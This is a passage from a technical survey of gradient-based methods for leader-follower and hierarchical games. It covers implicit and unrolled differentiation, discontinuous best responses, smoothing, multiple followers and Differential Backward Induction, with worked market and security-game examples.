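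The guarantee also applies only to the chosen opponent. In the quadratic example, let the follower restart at $y=0$ and take steps of size 0.1. After three steps, the leader's cost is about $-0.06x^2$, so the leader can lower it by moving away from the equilibrium. After four steps, the cost is about $0.14x^2$ and the origin is a minimum, as it is against a perfect opponent. A leader trained against too weak an algorithm can therefore learn a strategy that does badly against a stronger one.

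Fiez and colleagues tested the method on the toy GAN in which the real data sit at zero. The discriminator restarted near zero and took ten steps before each generator update, and the generator moved steadily to the correct answer. It did so even when it followed only its partial derivative, so restarting was enough to stop the cycling. Differentiating through the steps sped up convergence. The game $xy$ shows why, since against an opponent that restarts at zero, the total derivative is $2T\eta x$, twice the partial derivative.

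They also trained a digit classifier against an attacker that alters the images to cause mistakes. The attacker took ten gradient steps, without the projection that such attacks normally use to keep the changes small. The classifier trained by differentiating through the attack resisted attacks better than one trained on the partial derivative, even when the attacks used different step sizes or numbers of steps. Its gradient did not grow exponentially with the number of attack steps, so the worst-case bound was far too loose here.

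## When the best response jumps or is not unique

Differentiating a best response makes sense only if the follower has a single best response to each $x$ and that response varies smoothly. The implicit gradient also requires the follower's second-derivative matrix $H$ to be invertible. An unconstrained follower with a smooth, strongly convex cost (one that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere) meets all these conditions. For other followers, the conditions need to be proved. Pan and Zhu, for example, show that their attacker has only one best response before they differentiate it.

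### A follower with two valleys

Let the follower's cost be

$$f_2=(y^2-1)^2-xy.$$

At $x=0$ this cost has two equally low minima, at $y=-1$ and $y=1$. The right minimum is lower when $x$ is positive and the left is lower when $x$ is negative, so the best response jumps from near $-1$ to near $1$ as $x$ increases through 0. Each minimum satisfies $4y^3-4y=x$, and the implicit formula gives the slope $dy/dx=1/(12y^2-4)$.

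Suppose the leader picks $x$ between $-2$ and 2 and has cost $f_1=y-\tfrac12x$. Just left of zero, its total derivative is $\tfrac18-\tfrac12=-0.375$, so it raises $x$. As $x$ passes zero, the leader's cost jumps from $-1$ to 1. The total derivative just right of zero is also $-0.375$, so the leader keeps raising $x$ until it reaches 2, where its cost is 0.19. The gradient doesn't reflect the jump because it depends only on the local minimum that the follower is in.

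A follower that learns by small gradient steps does not jump at zero. It stays in the left valley for as long as that valley exists:

| $x$ | Best response | Follower in the left valley | Slope there | Leader's total derivative there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 or 1 | −1.000 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 1.107 | −0.838 | 0.23 | −0.27 |
| 1.414 | 1.144 | −0.707 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.539 | 1.155 | −0.587 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

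The leader settles at $x=\sqrt2$ against this follower, with a cost of $-1.41$. The point satisfies every condition for a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, but the follower's cost there is 1.25, and it could get $-1.52$ at its other local minimum. If the follower moved to that minimum, the leader's cost would rise to 0.44.

At $x\approx1.54$ the left valley disappears. The curvature $12y^2-4$ at its minimum reaches zero, so the slope $dy/dx$ of the follower's response becomes infinite, and the follower slides to the right valley at $y\approx1.15$. Lowering $x$ a little does not bring the follower back, because the right valley lasts until $x$ falls to about $-1.54$.

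No small change to the follower's cost can remove this problem. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems*, consider a follower whose cost has two valleys at one value of $x$ and a single valley at another. If the curvature were never zero at a stationary point, the implicit function theorem would imply that both valleys persist, moving smoothly, from the first value of $x$ to the second. One valley must therefore vanish at a point of zero curvature between them, and this is still true after any sufficiently small smooth change to the cost. The follower's gradient descent also slows down near that point, and the leader cannot tell in advance how many steps the follower will need.

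### Breaking ties

At $x=0$ the follower is indifferent between the valleys, but the leader prefers the one at $y=-1$. In an *optimistic* Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and in a *pessimistic* one it breaks them against the leader. The optimistic equilibrium here is $x=0$, $y=-1$, with a cost of $-1$ for the leader. There is no pessimistic equilibrium. The leader can improve on any negative $x$ by moving slightly closer to zero, and its cost approaches $-1$ as it does so, but at zero itself the follower picks $y=1$ and the leader's cost is 1.

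Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, proves that an optimistic equilibrium always exists in games where both players randomise over finitely many actions. The leader's commitments, each paired with a best response to it, form a closed, bounded set, so the leader's continuous payoff has a maximum on it. Pessimistic tie-breaking removes some of those pairs, and the remaining set may not be closed, so a maximum may not exist.

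The leader may be unable to bring about an optimistic equilibrium. In one of Sinha's examples, the follower is indifferent between two actions only when the leader mixes its own two equally, and otherwise plays one action with certainty. The leader does best if the follower also mixes equally. The optimistic equilibrium assumes that the follower does, but the leader cannot induce this by committing to a nearby mix. In the two-valley game, by contrast, the leader can secure almost its optimistic payoff by choosing $x$ slightly below zero.

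A follower's best response can jump even when its problem is convex. For example, if the follower's cost is $-xy$ and $y$ lies between $-1$ and 1, its best response switches from one end to the other at $x=0$. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) recounts an earlier proof that, with such followers, the leader's objective can be discontinuous and may have no stationary points.

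### Limits that start to bind

A unique, continuous response can still have kinks. Suppose firm 2 in the duopoly can make at most 0.3 units. Its best response is then

$$r(q_1)=\min\left(0.3,\ \frac{1-q_1}{2}\right).$$

When $q_1$ is below 0.4, the limit binds and firm 2 does not react to small changes in $q_1$, so the slope of its best response is 0. Above 0.4 the slope is $-\tfrac12$, as before. Firm 1's profit has two peaks, 0.1225 at $q_1=0.35$ and 0.125 at $q_1=0.5$, with a V-shaped dip between them at 0.4. A leader that starts below 0.4 and follows its gradient ends up at the lower peak.

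The implicit gradient works on either side of the kink. Where a limit binds, the leader treats it as an equation and differentiates the follower's remaining choices. This requires *strict complementarity*, which means that relaxing any binding limit would benefit the follower at a positive rate. Small changes in $x$ then leave the same limits binding. Firm 2 would gain at the rate $0.4-q_1$ from extra capacity, so the condition fails at $q_1=0.4$, where firm 2 produces at its limit but would not produce more if it could.

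At a kink, the chain rule gives a set of gradients, the Clarke subdifferential, rather than a single gradient. In the example, firm 1's marginal profit at 0.4 can be anything from $-0.1$ to 0.1. This range includes zero, so the point counts as stationary even though it is the worst choice nearby. *Bi-ZOL* (2026) notes that a leader who observes only the follower's responses cannot construct this set, and uses randomised smoothing to approximate a gradient instead.

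### Followers with many optima

A large neural network usually has infinitely many optimal settings of its weights, so $H$ is singular and the equation for the slope has many solutions. For example, if a follower chooses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to minimize $\tfrac12(y_1+y_2-x)^2$, every point on the line $y_1+y_2=x$ is a best response. Starting from the origin, gradient descent reaches $(\tfrac x2,\tfrac x2)$, while adjusting only $y_1$ reaches $(x,0)$. A leader whose cost depends on $y_1$ alone therefore needs to know which algorithm the follower uses.

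Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, build this dependence into the game. Their *selection map* takes the leader's action and the follower's current position and returns the stationary point that the follower will reach. A follower already at a stationary point must stay there. If the follower moves continuously down its gradient, and the set of stationary points keeps its shape as $x$ changes, the selected point varies smoothly near local minima. At a local minimum its slope is

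$$-H^{\dagger}C,$$

where the *pseudo-inverse* $H^\dagger$ picks the smallest of the possible slopes. In the example this gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which is the slope for gradient descent.

The condition on shape fails, for example, if the two-valley follower has a second coordinate and its cost is $(y_1^2+y_2^2-1)^2-xy_1$. At $x=0$ every point on the unit circle is optimal. At any positive $x$ the only minimum is near $(1,0)$, and gradient descent moves a follower that starts at $(0,1)$ a quarter of the way round the circle to reach it.

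Arbel and Mairal also use the formula to correct the unrolled gradient, by adding the implicit response for the part of the follower's adjustment that the unrolled steps have not completed. In the duopoly, five steps give a slope of $-0.336$ and the correction adds $-0.164$, for a total of exactly $-\tfrac12$. The leader can therefore unroll a fixed number of steps without shifting the equilibrium.

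The follower's starting point matters as much as its algorithm. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) compares a *cold start*, in which the follower restarts from the same weights after every move by the leader, with a *warm start*, in which it continues from its current weights. The two give the same result if the follower's cost is strongly convex and the follower trains to convergence each time, but they can give very different results if the cost has many optima.

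In one experiment, the leader designed a single synthetic image with a soft label, which spreads its weight over the ten classes. The follower trained a classifier on that image alone, and the leader tried to make that classifier accurate on real images. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a new classifier trained from scratch on the final image from the warm-start run.

| Real images | Cold start | Warm start | Warm start, then retrained |
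|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 30.7% | 90.8% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 33.2% | 88.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 17.6% | 50.3% | 10.2% |

Guessing would give 10%. During the warm-start run, the leader kept changing the image and its label, and the classifier learned something from each version. That knowledge was stored in the follower's weights rather than in the leader's final choice, so a leader gains almost nothing by publishing that choice to a new follower.

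Neither optimistic nor pessimistic tie-breaking describes this behaviour. Arbel and Mairal point out that training cannot select among a model's optima to help or hurt the leader, because it has no access to the validation data that define the leader's cost.

### Staying on one branch or smoothing the leader's cost

In *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) assume that $H$ is nonsingular at all of the follower's stationary points for every $x$. The minimum in each valley then traces a smooth branch as $x$ changes, and a leader who lets the follower continue from its last position can track one branch with ordinary gradients. The leader no longer tracks the global best response, which can still jump between branches. The two-valley follower satisfies the assumption only on ranges of $x$ that exclude $-1.54$ and $1.54$.

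If the leader also optimises the follower's starting point to help the follower avoid poor local minima, the follower effectively drops out of the problem. Bolte and colleagues prove this for a fixed number of small gradient steps. The leader can offset the steps by adjusting the start, so the only stationary points are those the leader would have if it chose $y$ itself. They also show that the method usually takes many iterations to drift away from a genuine solution, which may explain why it sometimes works in practice.

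Jiang and colleagues accept the jumps and smooth the leader's cost instead. Like Fiez and colleagues in 2021, they define the follower as an algorithm with a fixed starting point, but they run it to convergence, so its response can jump. The leader minimises its average cost over random shifts of $x$ with standard deviation $\xi$. It estimates the gradient of this average from sampled costs, without differentiating the follower's response.

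In the two-valley game, with a follower that restarts at $y=0$, averaging turns the jump at zero into a steep slope. With $\xi=0.1$, the leader's derivative at zero is about 7.6 instead of $-0.375$, and the leader stops at $x\approx-0.25$, where its objective value is $-0.91$. With $\xi=0.01$, it stops at about $-0.03$ with an objective value of $-0.99$, but the derivative at zero rises to about 79. Less smoothing thus brings the leader closer to the best achievable value but requires shorter steps. In general, the bound on the gradient grows as $1/\xi$ and the bound on how fast it changes grows as $1/\xi^2$. Each sample also requires a new run of the follower's algorithm. In tests on zero-sum games, the method converged from every random start, while gradient descent-ascent cycled in several cases.

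Another option is to keep several candidate responses, as methods that train an ensemble of followers do.

### Smoothing the follower's choice

Sinha regularises the follower. In these games an uncertain event, such as where animals will be, affects both players' payoffs, and each player has its own attitude to risk. Both maximise a utility between 0 and 1. Under the main example, *entropic utility*, a reward that takes the value $z_k$ with probability $p_k$ is worth

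$$-\frac1\theta\log\sum_kp_k e^{-\theta z_k},$$

where a larger $\theta$ gives more weight to bad outcomes. A risk-averse follower may strictly prefer to randomise, because mixing actions hedges against the uncertain event.

Sinha gives two conditions under which the best response is unique and continuous. First, the follower's utility must be strictly concave except between rewards that differ by a constant, a condition that entropic utility meets. Second, no two different mixtures of the follower's tied actions can give the same rewards in every event. Even then, the response can have kinks. In one family of these games, the probability of an action stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly.

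To remove the kinks, Sinha adds a small bonus for randomising to the follower's utility $U_2$:

$$y_\epsilon(x)=\arg\max_y\Big\{U_2(x,y)-\epsilon\sum_jy_j\log y_j\Big\}.$$

The sum with its minus sign is the *entropy* of the follower's choice. Its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so the follower gives every action some probability and no lower limit binds. It also makes the objective strictly concave. The response is therefore unique and smooth, and its derivative solves

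$$\begin{pmatrix}B&-\mathbf 1\\ \mathbf 1^\top&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}dy_\epsilon/dx\\ d\kappa/dx\end{pmatrix}=-\begin{pmatrix}\partial^2U_2/\partial y\,\partial x\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\frac{\partial^2U_2}{\partial y^2}-\epsilon\,\mathrm{diag}(1/y_j).$$

This is the implicit formula with an extra row that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and $\kappa$ is the multiplier for that constraint. The system always has exactly one solution. The algorithm uses it as follows:

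1. Start from a random commitment with $\epsilon=10^{-3}$.
2. Compute the follower's smoothed response and its derivative, and from them the leader's gradient.
3. Step up the gradient and project the result to the nearest valid commitment. Keep it if the leader's utility rises enough, and otherwise halve the step size.
4. When progress stops or the allotted iterations run out, reduce $\epsilon$ and continue from the same point, down to $10^{-6}$.
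5. Repeat from other random starts, compute the follower's exact response to each final commitment, and return the commitment with the highest true utility for the leader.

The bonus costs a follower with $n$ actions at most $\epsilon\log n$ in utility. The leader's loss depends on how far the smoothed response strays from the exact one. If $d$ is the largest such distance over all commitments, adding up the changes in the probabilities, the leader ends up within $2d$ of the best possible utility, and $d$ shrinks to zero with $\epsilon$. If the follower's utility also curves downwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, the loss is at most

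$$2\sqrt{\frac{2n\,\epsilon\log n}{\mu}}.$$

With 400 actions, $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ and $\mu=1$, this is 0.14, a large loss on a scale from 0 to 1.

These guarantees assume that at least one restart finds the global maximum of the leader's smoothed utility. Sinha proves that getting within a small fixed distance of the best utility is NP-hard. The proof uses the kinks where action probabilities rise from zero. When the probabilities of two actions rise in opposite directions, their sum is an absolute value, and with enough such pairs, the leader's problem can encode splitting a graph to cut as many edges as possible.

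A smaller $\epsilon$ also makes the response steeper wherever the original response jumps. Without the bonus, a risk-neutral follower with two actions always plays the better one. With it, the follower plays the first action with probability $1/(1+e^{-d/\epsilon})$, where $d$ is now that action's advantage over the second. At a tie, the slope of this probability in $d$ is $1/(4\epsilon)$, which is 250 at $\epsilon=10^{-3}$ and 250,000 at $\epsilon=10^{-6}$.

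Regularisation works here because the follower's problem is already concave. In the two-valley game, a small penalty leaves both valleys in place. Adding $\tfrac52y^2$ to the follower's cost merges them, but the follower's best response at $x=0$ is then $y=0$, which was the top of the hill between the original valleys.

Sinha compared the gradient method with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on simulated security games in which a defender could protect half of 40 to 400 targets. Gurobi worked on an exact formulation of the problem, and each method had one hour per game. On small and medium games, the gradient method finished much earlier with similar utility for the defender. On the largest games, both ran out of time, neither was consistently better, and Gurobi's results varied more. Sinha did not require these games to satisfy the uniqueness condition, so the error bound may not apply to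 them.

A second test used 1,592 location records from elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, grouped into ten targets for poachers, with two patrol teams as defenders. For risk-neutral poachers, whose best response jumps between targets, Sinha solved a separate problem for each target instead of using gradients. Each problem allowed only the patrol plans that make that target the poachers' best choice, and Sinha kept the best solution overall. This handles the jumps exactly but requires one optimisation per possible response, so it suits only followers with a short list of actions.

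The implicit gradient applied when poachers were risk-averse. When each team could visit only one target, the highest probability of attack on any target fell from 100% with risk-neutral poachers to 27% at $\theta=1$ and 18% at $\theta=5$. The defender responded by concentrating patrols where elephants were most common. On later data not used in the optimisation, plans that allowed for risk did about as well as risk-neutral plans or better. The gains were largest against the most risk-averse poachers, and close to zero when a team could visit several targets on one patrol.

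## Several followers and several levels

When a road authority sets a toll for thousands of drivers, each driver's best route depends on the toll and on the routes the others take. The drivers' joint response is therefore an equilibrium of a game among themselves. The authority can differentiate this response too, but its slope depends on how the drivers react to each other.

### A response that is itself an equilibrium

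Let the leader pick $x$ and have cost $f_1(x,y)$, where $y=(y_1,\dots,y_k)$ collects the choices of $k$ followers and follower $i$ has cost $g_i(x,y)$. At an equilibrium where every follower is free to move, all of their gradients are zero:

$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial y_i}(x,y)=0,\qquad i=1,\dots,k.$$

These conditions must still hold after a small change in $x$, just as the single follower's condition did. Differentiating all of them together gives the formula in Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*:

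$$\frac{dy}{dx}=-J_F^{-1}C,\qquad \frac{df_1}{dx}=\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x}-C^\top J_F^{-\top}\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}.$$

Here $C$ stacks the cross-derivatives $\partial^2g_i/\partial y_i\,\partial x$, and $J_F$ is the followers' game Jacobian. The diagonal blocks of $J_F$ are the Hessians of each follower's cost in its own action, and the off-diagonal blocks measure how much one follower's action changes the gradient of another's cost.

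Suppose a third firm joins the duopoly. Firm 1 leads, firms 2 and 3 follow, and the price is $1-q_1-q_2-q_3$. Then

$$J_F=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{dy}{dx}=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac13\\-\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}.$$

If firm 1 makes an extra unit, each follower on its own would cut output by half a unit. But each also gains room from the other's cut, so both cut by only a third. A leader that overlooks this and inverts each follower's curvature separately does very badly:

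| Slope firm 1 assumes for each follower | $q_1$ | Each follower's quantity | Price | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ (Nash) | $\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac1{16}$ |
| $-\tfrac13$ (correct) | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac16$ | $\tfrac16$ | $\tfrac1{12}$ |
| $-\tfrac12$ (followers treated separately) | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

In the last row, firm 1 expects the followers to cut their combined output by as much as it raises its own. It keeps expanding until the price is zero, and earns less than if it had ignored the followers' responses.

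As with a single follower, the leader can avoid storing the matrix by solving a linear system with repeated backpropagation. But $J_F$ is usually not symmetric, so conjugate gradient no longer applies and the leader needs a solver for general matrices.

### When the followers have several equilibria

The formula requires $J_F$ to be invertible, but $J_F$ can be singular even when every follower has a unique best response to the others. In the heated rooms from the first section, each occupant's cost is strictly convex in their own setting, yet any pair of equal settings is an equilibrium and $J_F$ is singular. Suppose a landlord charges both occupants a price $x$ per unit of heat. Each occupant then wants to set their heater $x$ below the other's. For any positive $x$, they keep lowering their settings until both heaters are off, so an arbitrarily small charge replaces a line of equilibria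 with a single point.

If the equilibria are isolated and $J_F$ is invertible at each, the formula gives the slope at whichever one the followers are playing. That equilibrium may disappear as $x$ changes, and the followers then jump to another, as the two-valley follower does.

The usual way to exclude both problems is to assume that the followers' game is *strongly monotone*. If $V(y)$ stacks the followers' gradients, there must be some $\mu>0$ such that

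$$\big(V(y')-V(y)\big)^\top(y'-y)\ \ge\ \mu\,\|y'-y\|^2$$

for every pair of points. The followers then have exactly one equilibrium, and $J_F$ is invertible everywhere. The three-firm market satisfies the condition with $\mu=1$, the smaller eigenvalue of $J_F$. The heated rooms fail it.

### Differential Backward Induction

Many hierarchies have more than two levels. A national government may recommend a policy to states, which recommend their own to counties, which set the actual policy. *Solving Structured Hierarchical Games Using Differential Backward Induction* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2021) models such cases as a tree of players. The root moves first, then its children all move at once, then their children, and so on down to the leaves. A player's payoff depends on its own action, its parent's action and the actions of all the leaves. A two-level tree with one leaf is an ordinary leader–follower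 game. If a two-level tree has several leaves and its root has nothing to decide, it is a simultaneous game among the leaves.

Backward induction solves a game with a few discrete moves by working out the last player's best move in every situation, then the second-to-last player's, and so on. With real-valued actions there are infinitely many situations. Differential Backward Induction passes derivatives up the tree instead. Let player $m$ have cost $f_m$, own curvature $H_m=\partial^2f_m/\partial x_m^2$ and cross-derivative $C_m$ with respect to its parent's action. One round goes like this:

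1. Each leaf takes a step along its own partial derivative and passes the identity matrix to its parent.
2. Each player above the leaves estimates how every child $m$ would respond to it, using the slope $-H_m^{-1}C_m$.
3. It multiplies each child's message by that child's slope. The result estimates how the leaves below would respond to its own action, and it passes this to its own parent.
4. It also uses the result to compute its total derivative and takes a step along it.

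Working from the leaves to the root, this gives player $i$ the derivative

$$\frac{df_i}{dx_i}=\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}+\sum_{\ell\ \text{below}\ i}\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_\ell}\prod_{m}\left(-H_m^{-1}C_m\right),$$

where $\ell$ runs over the leaves below $i$ and $m$ over the players on the path from leaf $\ell$ up to $i$, including $\ell$ but not $i$. All derivatives are evaluated at the current actions, so no player has to wait for those below to finish adapting.

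The slopes in this product are exact for a leader with one follower. In larger trees they leave out two effects, one of which is how siblings react to one another. This omission is the error in the last row of the market table. The three-firm market is a valid two-level tree, and Differential Backward Induction with equal learning rates settles at a price of zero in this market.

The slopes also ignore that a player in the middle takes account of the players below it. Consider a chain in which the root picks $x$, the middle player $y$ and the leaf $z$:

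$$f_1=\tfrac12(z-1)^2+\tfrac12x^2,\qquad f_2=\tfrac12(y-x)^2+\tfrac12z^2,\qquad f_3=\tfrac12(z-y)^2.$$

The leaf copies $y$, so the middle player minimises $\tfrac12(y-x)^2+\tfrac12y^2$ and picks $y=\tfrac12x$. But the method estimates the slope of this response as 1 instead of $\tfrac12$, because it uses the curvature $H_2=1$, which holds $z$ fixed. The root therefore settles at $x=\tfrac23$ with a cost of 0.444, although it could get 0.400 at $x=0.4$. Computing the correct slopes for middle players would require differentiating their total derivatives, which in general involves third derivatives of the costs of the players below them.

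### Resting points and subgame-perfect equilibria

Li and colleagues use the same local convergence test as for simultaneous gradient play, but with the derivatives of the new updates in place of the game Jacobian. If all the eigenvalues $\lambda$ pass the test, the learning rate must also be below the smallest value of $2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)/|\lambda|^2$. With small enough steps, play from a random start has probability zero of ending at a saddle point. Li and colleagues conclude that the method converges to a stable point with probability one, but their proof does not rule out cycles or divergence, and a game may have no stable point.

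Differential Backward Induction is meant to approximate a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each player has a plan for every history of earlier moves, and the plans form a Nash equilibrium from every history onwards, including those that never occur. The method returns one list of actions, not plans. Even along that one path, gradients compare only nearby actions, so a player may be at a poor local optimum, or the others' reactions may keep it at a minimum of its own payoff. The incomplete slopes add further error.

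Li and colleagues measured how often such failures occur in random games with polynomial payoffs. They generated 100,000 games of each type and looked for stable resting points. They then tested whether each player was at a local maximum of its payoff, given the estimated responses of the players below it. The ranges cover three ways of drawing the coefficients.

| Players at each level | Games with a stable resting point | Share of those that passed the test |
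|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 53–60% | 87–89% |
| 1, 2 | 32–37% | 60–66% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 47–51% | 64–67% |
| 1, 1, 2 | 14–21% | 60–62% |

The test uses the same estimated slopes as the method, so in the larger trees some of the points that passed may not be equilibria either.

### Epidemics, public goods and security

The first comparison used three polynomial games: a chain of three players who each choose one number, a chain whose players each choose three numbers, and a chain whose last player is replaced by two leaves. The baselines were simultaneous gradient play and four variants that correct its steps with second derivatives. Differential Backward Induction drove the players' total derivatives towards zero in all three games. The baselines mostly did not, as expected, because they are designed to find Nash equilibria, where the total derivatives are generally not zero. Differential Backward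 Induction took 14% to 42% longer than simultaneous gradient play.

Li and colleagues also report almost no regret at the points the method found, but they measured regret by rerunning the method for each player in turn. This test cannot move a player from a resting point of the method, even if the player could gain by moving in some other way. In the first game, the reported solution has the root at $-0.34$ with a payoff of about 3.26. The root can get about 3.41 by moving to $-0.23$ if the middle player and the leaf respond optimally.

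The other experiments used a more independent measure. For each player, it was the largest gain from switching to any action on a grid of alternatives, with the game below solved again for each one. The baseline was *best-response dynamics*, in which players repeatedly switch to the best action found on a grid, with the levels below solved again for every candidate.

In the epidemic game, each government picks the share of normal social contacts to allow. Only the lowest level's choices take effect, and each player weighs infections, the cost of restrictions and a penalty for departing from the recommendation of the government above it. Li and colleagues tested two-level games with 20 and 50 lowest-level players, and three-level games with two states and 4 or 10 counties. Differential Backward Induction reached lower regret than the baseline, and its advantage grew with the number of players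 and levels. Its running time hardly changed when the number of lowest-level players more than doubled, while the baseline's rose sharply.

The public-goods game used a well-known friendship network of 34 karate club members. Each member decides how much to invest in something that also benefits their friends. Two subclub leaders recommend investments to their members, and the root cares about everyone's total payoff. The baseline had higher regret at every grid spacing from 0.5 down to 0.05 and took orders of magnitude longer.

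In the security game, a government advises three industry sectors, which advise six organisations. An organisation that invests $x$ in security stops an attack with probability $x/(1+x)$, and a successful attack can spread to the others. With a coarse grid, the baseline was about ten times slower than Differential Backward Induction and had clearly higher regret. A fine grid brought its regret down to the same level, but took nearly two hours at a spacing of 0.02 and nearly seven at 0.01, compared with several seconds for Differential Backward Induction.

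These results suggest that the missing terms in the slopes did little harm here. One likely reason is that the penalty for ignoring a parent's recommendation ties each player mainly to its parent and not to its siblings. The terms matter far more in a market of close competitors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs every player's exact payoff function.

### Replacing second derivatives with a penalty

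Niu and colleagues try to avoid second derivatives entirely. Their method adapts one for a single follower, and each round has four steps:

1. Run gradient steps on the followers' game until they are close to its equilibrium $z$.
2. Find the $y$ that minimises $f_1(x,y)+\lambda\sum_ig_i(x,y_i,z_{-i})$, where $z_{-i}$ holds the other followers at their equilibrium actions.
3. Move $x$ a step down the gradient

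$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x}(x,y)+\lambda\sum_i\left[\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x}(x,y_i,z_{-i})-\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x}(x,z)\right].$$

4. Increase $\lambda$.

The weight $\lambda$ penalises followers for leaving their best responses, so $y$ differs from $z$ only by a shift of about $1/\lambda$ in the leader's favour. Multiplying the resulting change in $\partial g_i/\partial x$ by $\lambda$ gives the effect of a follower's response using only first derivatives. With one follower, the expression approaches the implicit gradient as $\lambda$ grows.

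The theorem states that the method finds a point where the leader's gradient is at most $\epsilon$ within a number of gradient evaluations proportional to $k^2\epsilon^{-6-\alpha}$, for any small $\alpha>0$. Halving $\epsilon$ raises this bound at least 64-fold, and doubling the number of followers, $k$, quadruples it. The leader takes only about $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps, and most of the computation goes into solving the followers' game more accurately as $\lambda$ grows. For a single follower, Niu and colleagues cite first-order methods that need roughly $\epsilon^{-2}$ evaluations or fewer. The theorem assumes a strongly monotone followers' game, smooth costs with bounded gradients, and followers' costs that are strongly convex in $x$ and the follower's own action together.

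With several followers that affect one another, however, the leader's update is wrong. Each bracket in step 3 measures one follower's shift with the others held fixed, so the result depends on the followers' separate curvatures and not on $J_F$. In the three-firm market, each bracket, multiplied by $\lambda$, tends to $-\tfrac12q_1$. The response term is then $-q_1$ instead of $-\tfrac23q_1$, and the leader again expands until the price is zero. The market does not satisfy the joint convexity assumption, but adding a multiple of $q_1^2$ to each follower's cost makes it do so without changing any firm's behaviour or the leader's update.

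The convergence proof bounds the error of a gradient that includes a term for how the other followers respond. The algorithm omits this term, which in the market example is $+\tfrac13q_1$, exactly the missing amount. Computing it requires $dy/dx$, which the method was designed to avoid. The stated rate therefore applies to the printed algorithm only if the followers' choices don't affect one another's gradients. Niu and colleagues report no experiments that might have revealed the problem.

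### Differentiating the equilibrium solver

A leader that backpropagates through an equilibrium solver includes the followers' reactions to one another automatically, because the solver computes them. The network-design method of Sakaue and Nakamura does this for *congestion games*, in which a very large number of small users share links whose costs rise with traffic. Such a game has a useful property: if link $i$ carries traffic $y_i$ and costs $c_i(y_i)$ to use, the equilibrium traffic minimises the single function

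$$\sum_i\int_0^{y_i}c_i(u)\,du.$$

The whole population therefore behaves like one follower with a convex cost. If the link costs are strictly increasing, the equilibrium traffic is unique.

The solver spreads users smoothly across the possible sets of links by giving each set $S$ a probability proportional to $e^{-c(S)}$, where $c(S)$ is the sum of the scores the solver keeps for the links in $S$. It computes these probabilities with a *decision diagram*, a graph in which every path from the top to an accepting end node represents one valid set of links. Many paths share nodes, which keeps the diagram small. One pass up the diagram adds up the weights, and one pass down turns them into traffic on each link. Both passes consist of ordinary arithmetic, so backpropagation works through them.

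| Network | What each user chooses | Number of options | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 cities | a round trip through every city | $1.5\times10^{10}$ | 23,479 |
| 48 cities | a round trip through every city | $1.0\times10^{12}$ | 35,388 |
| Uninett (internet) | links that join five sites | $8.9\times10^{22}$ | 3,284 |
| TW Telecom (internet) | links that join five sites | $7.1\times10^{28}$ | 5,583 |

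Sakaue and Nakamura knew of no existing method for problems of this size. They compared theirs with a heuristic that shifts capacity towards links with above-average traffic and restarts at random when it stops improving. In two minutes, the gradient method found designs with lower total costs for the users than the heuristic did. Running 100, 200 or 300 solver steps made little difference to the result. A network with five links was small enough to check the answer by exhaustive search. The gradient method matched the best total cost under both cost functions, reducing the total from 7.00 to 6.44 under one and from 5.68 to 3.52 under the other. It took less than 20 milliseconds, compared with about 1,000 seconds for the search.

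They have no proof that the solver's derivative converges to the derivative of the true equilibrium. Dense networks can also make the diagram too large to build.

Another option is to keep the implicit gradient but solve its linear system with the same methods used to solve the game. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, do this to infer how rational two players are from their observed moves. In the model, players choose noisily, favouring actions with higher payoffs, which makes the equilibrium of a zero-sum game unique and smooth. Solving the linear system for the equilibrium's derivative then amounts to solving a second zero-sum problem. Alternating smoothed best responses solves both problems and was orders of magnitude faster than earlier solvers on random games and one-card poker.

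### Predicting the equilibrium with a network

The methods so far assume that the followers' equilibrium is unique, which is usually false in general games where players randomise over a short list of actions. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* changes the equilibrium concept. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. In a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation. The equilibria of either kind form a convex set, so exactly one has the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread probabilities. If the definition also allows equilibria in which a player could gain up to 0.01 by disobeying, the highest-entropy equilibrium varies continuously with the payoffs and has a derivative almost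 everywhere.

Computing that derivative exactly means differentiating through a large convex optimisation problem, so the method trains a network to predict the equilibrium from the payoffs. The network trains on random two-player games with 2 to 16 actions each and needs no solved examples, because its loss comes from the dual of the entropy problem. Its weights are then frozen, and a second network, the generator, is trained to act as the leader. The generator takes a description of a situation and outputs the rules of a game. The first network predicts how the players will behave, and backpropagating through that prediction gives the gradient for improving the rules. Once trained, the generator designs a game in one forward pass, whereas the implicit and unrolled methods must run a new optimisation for each situation.

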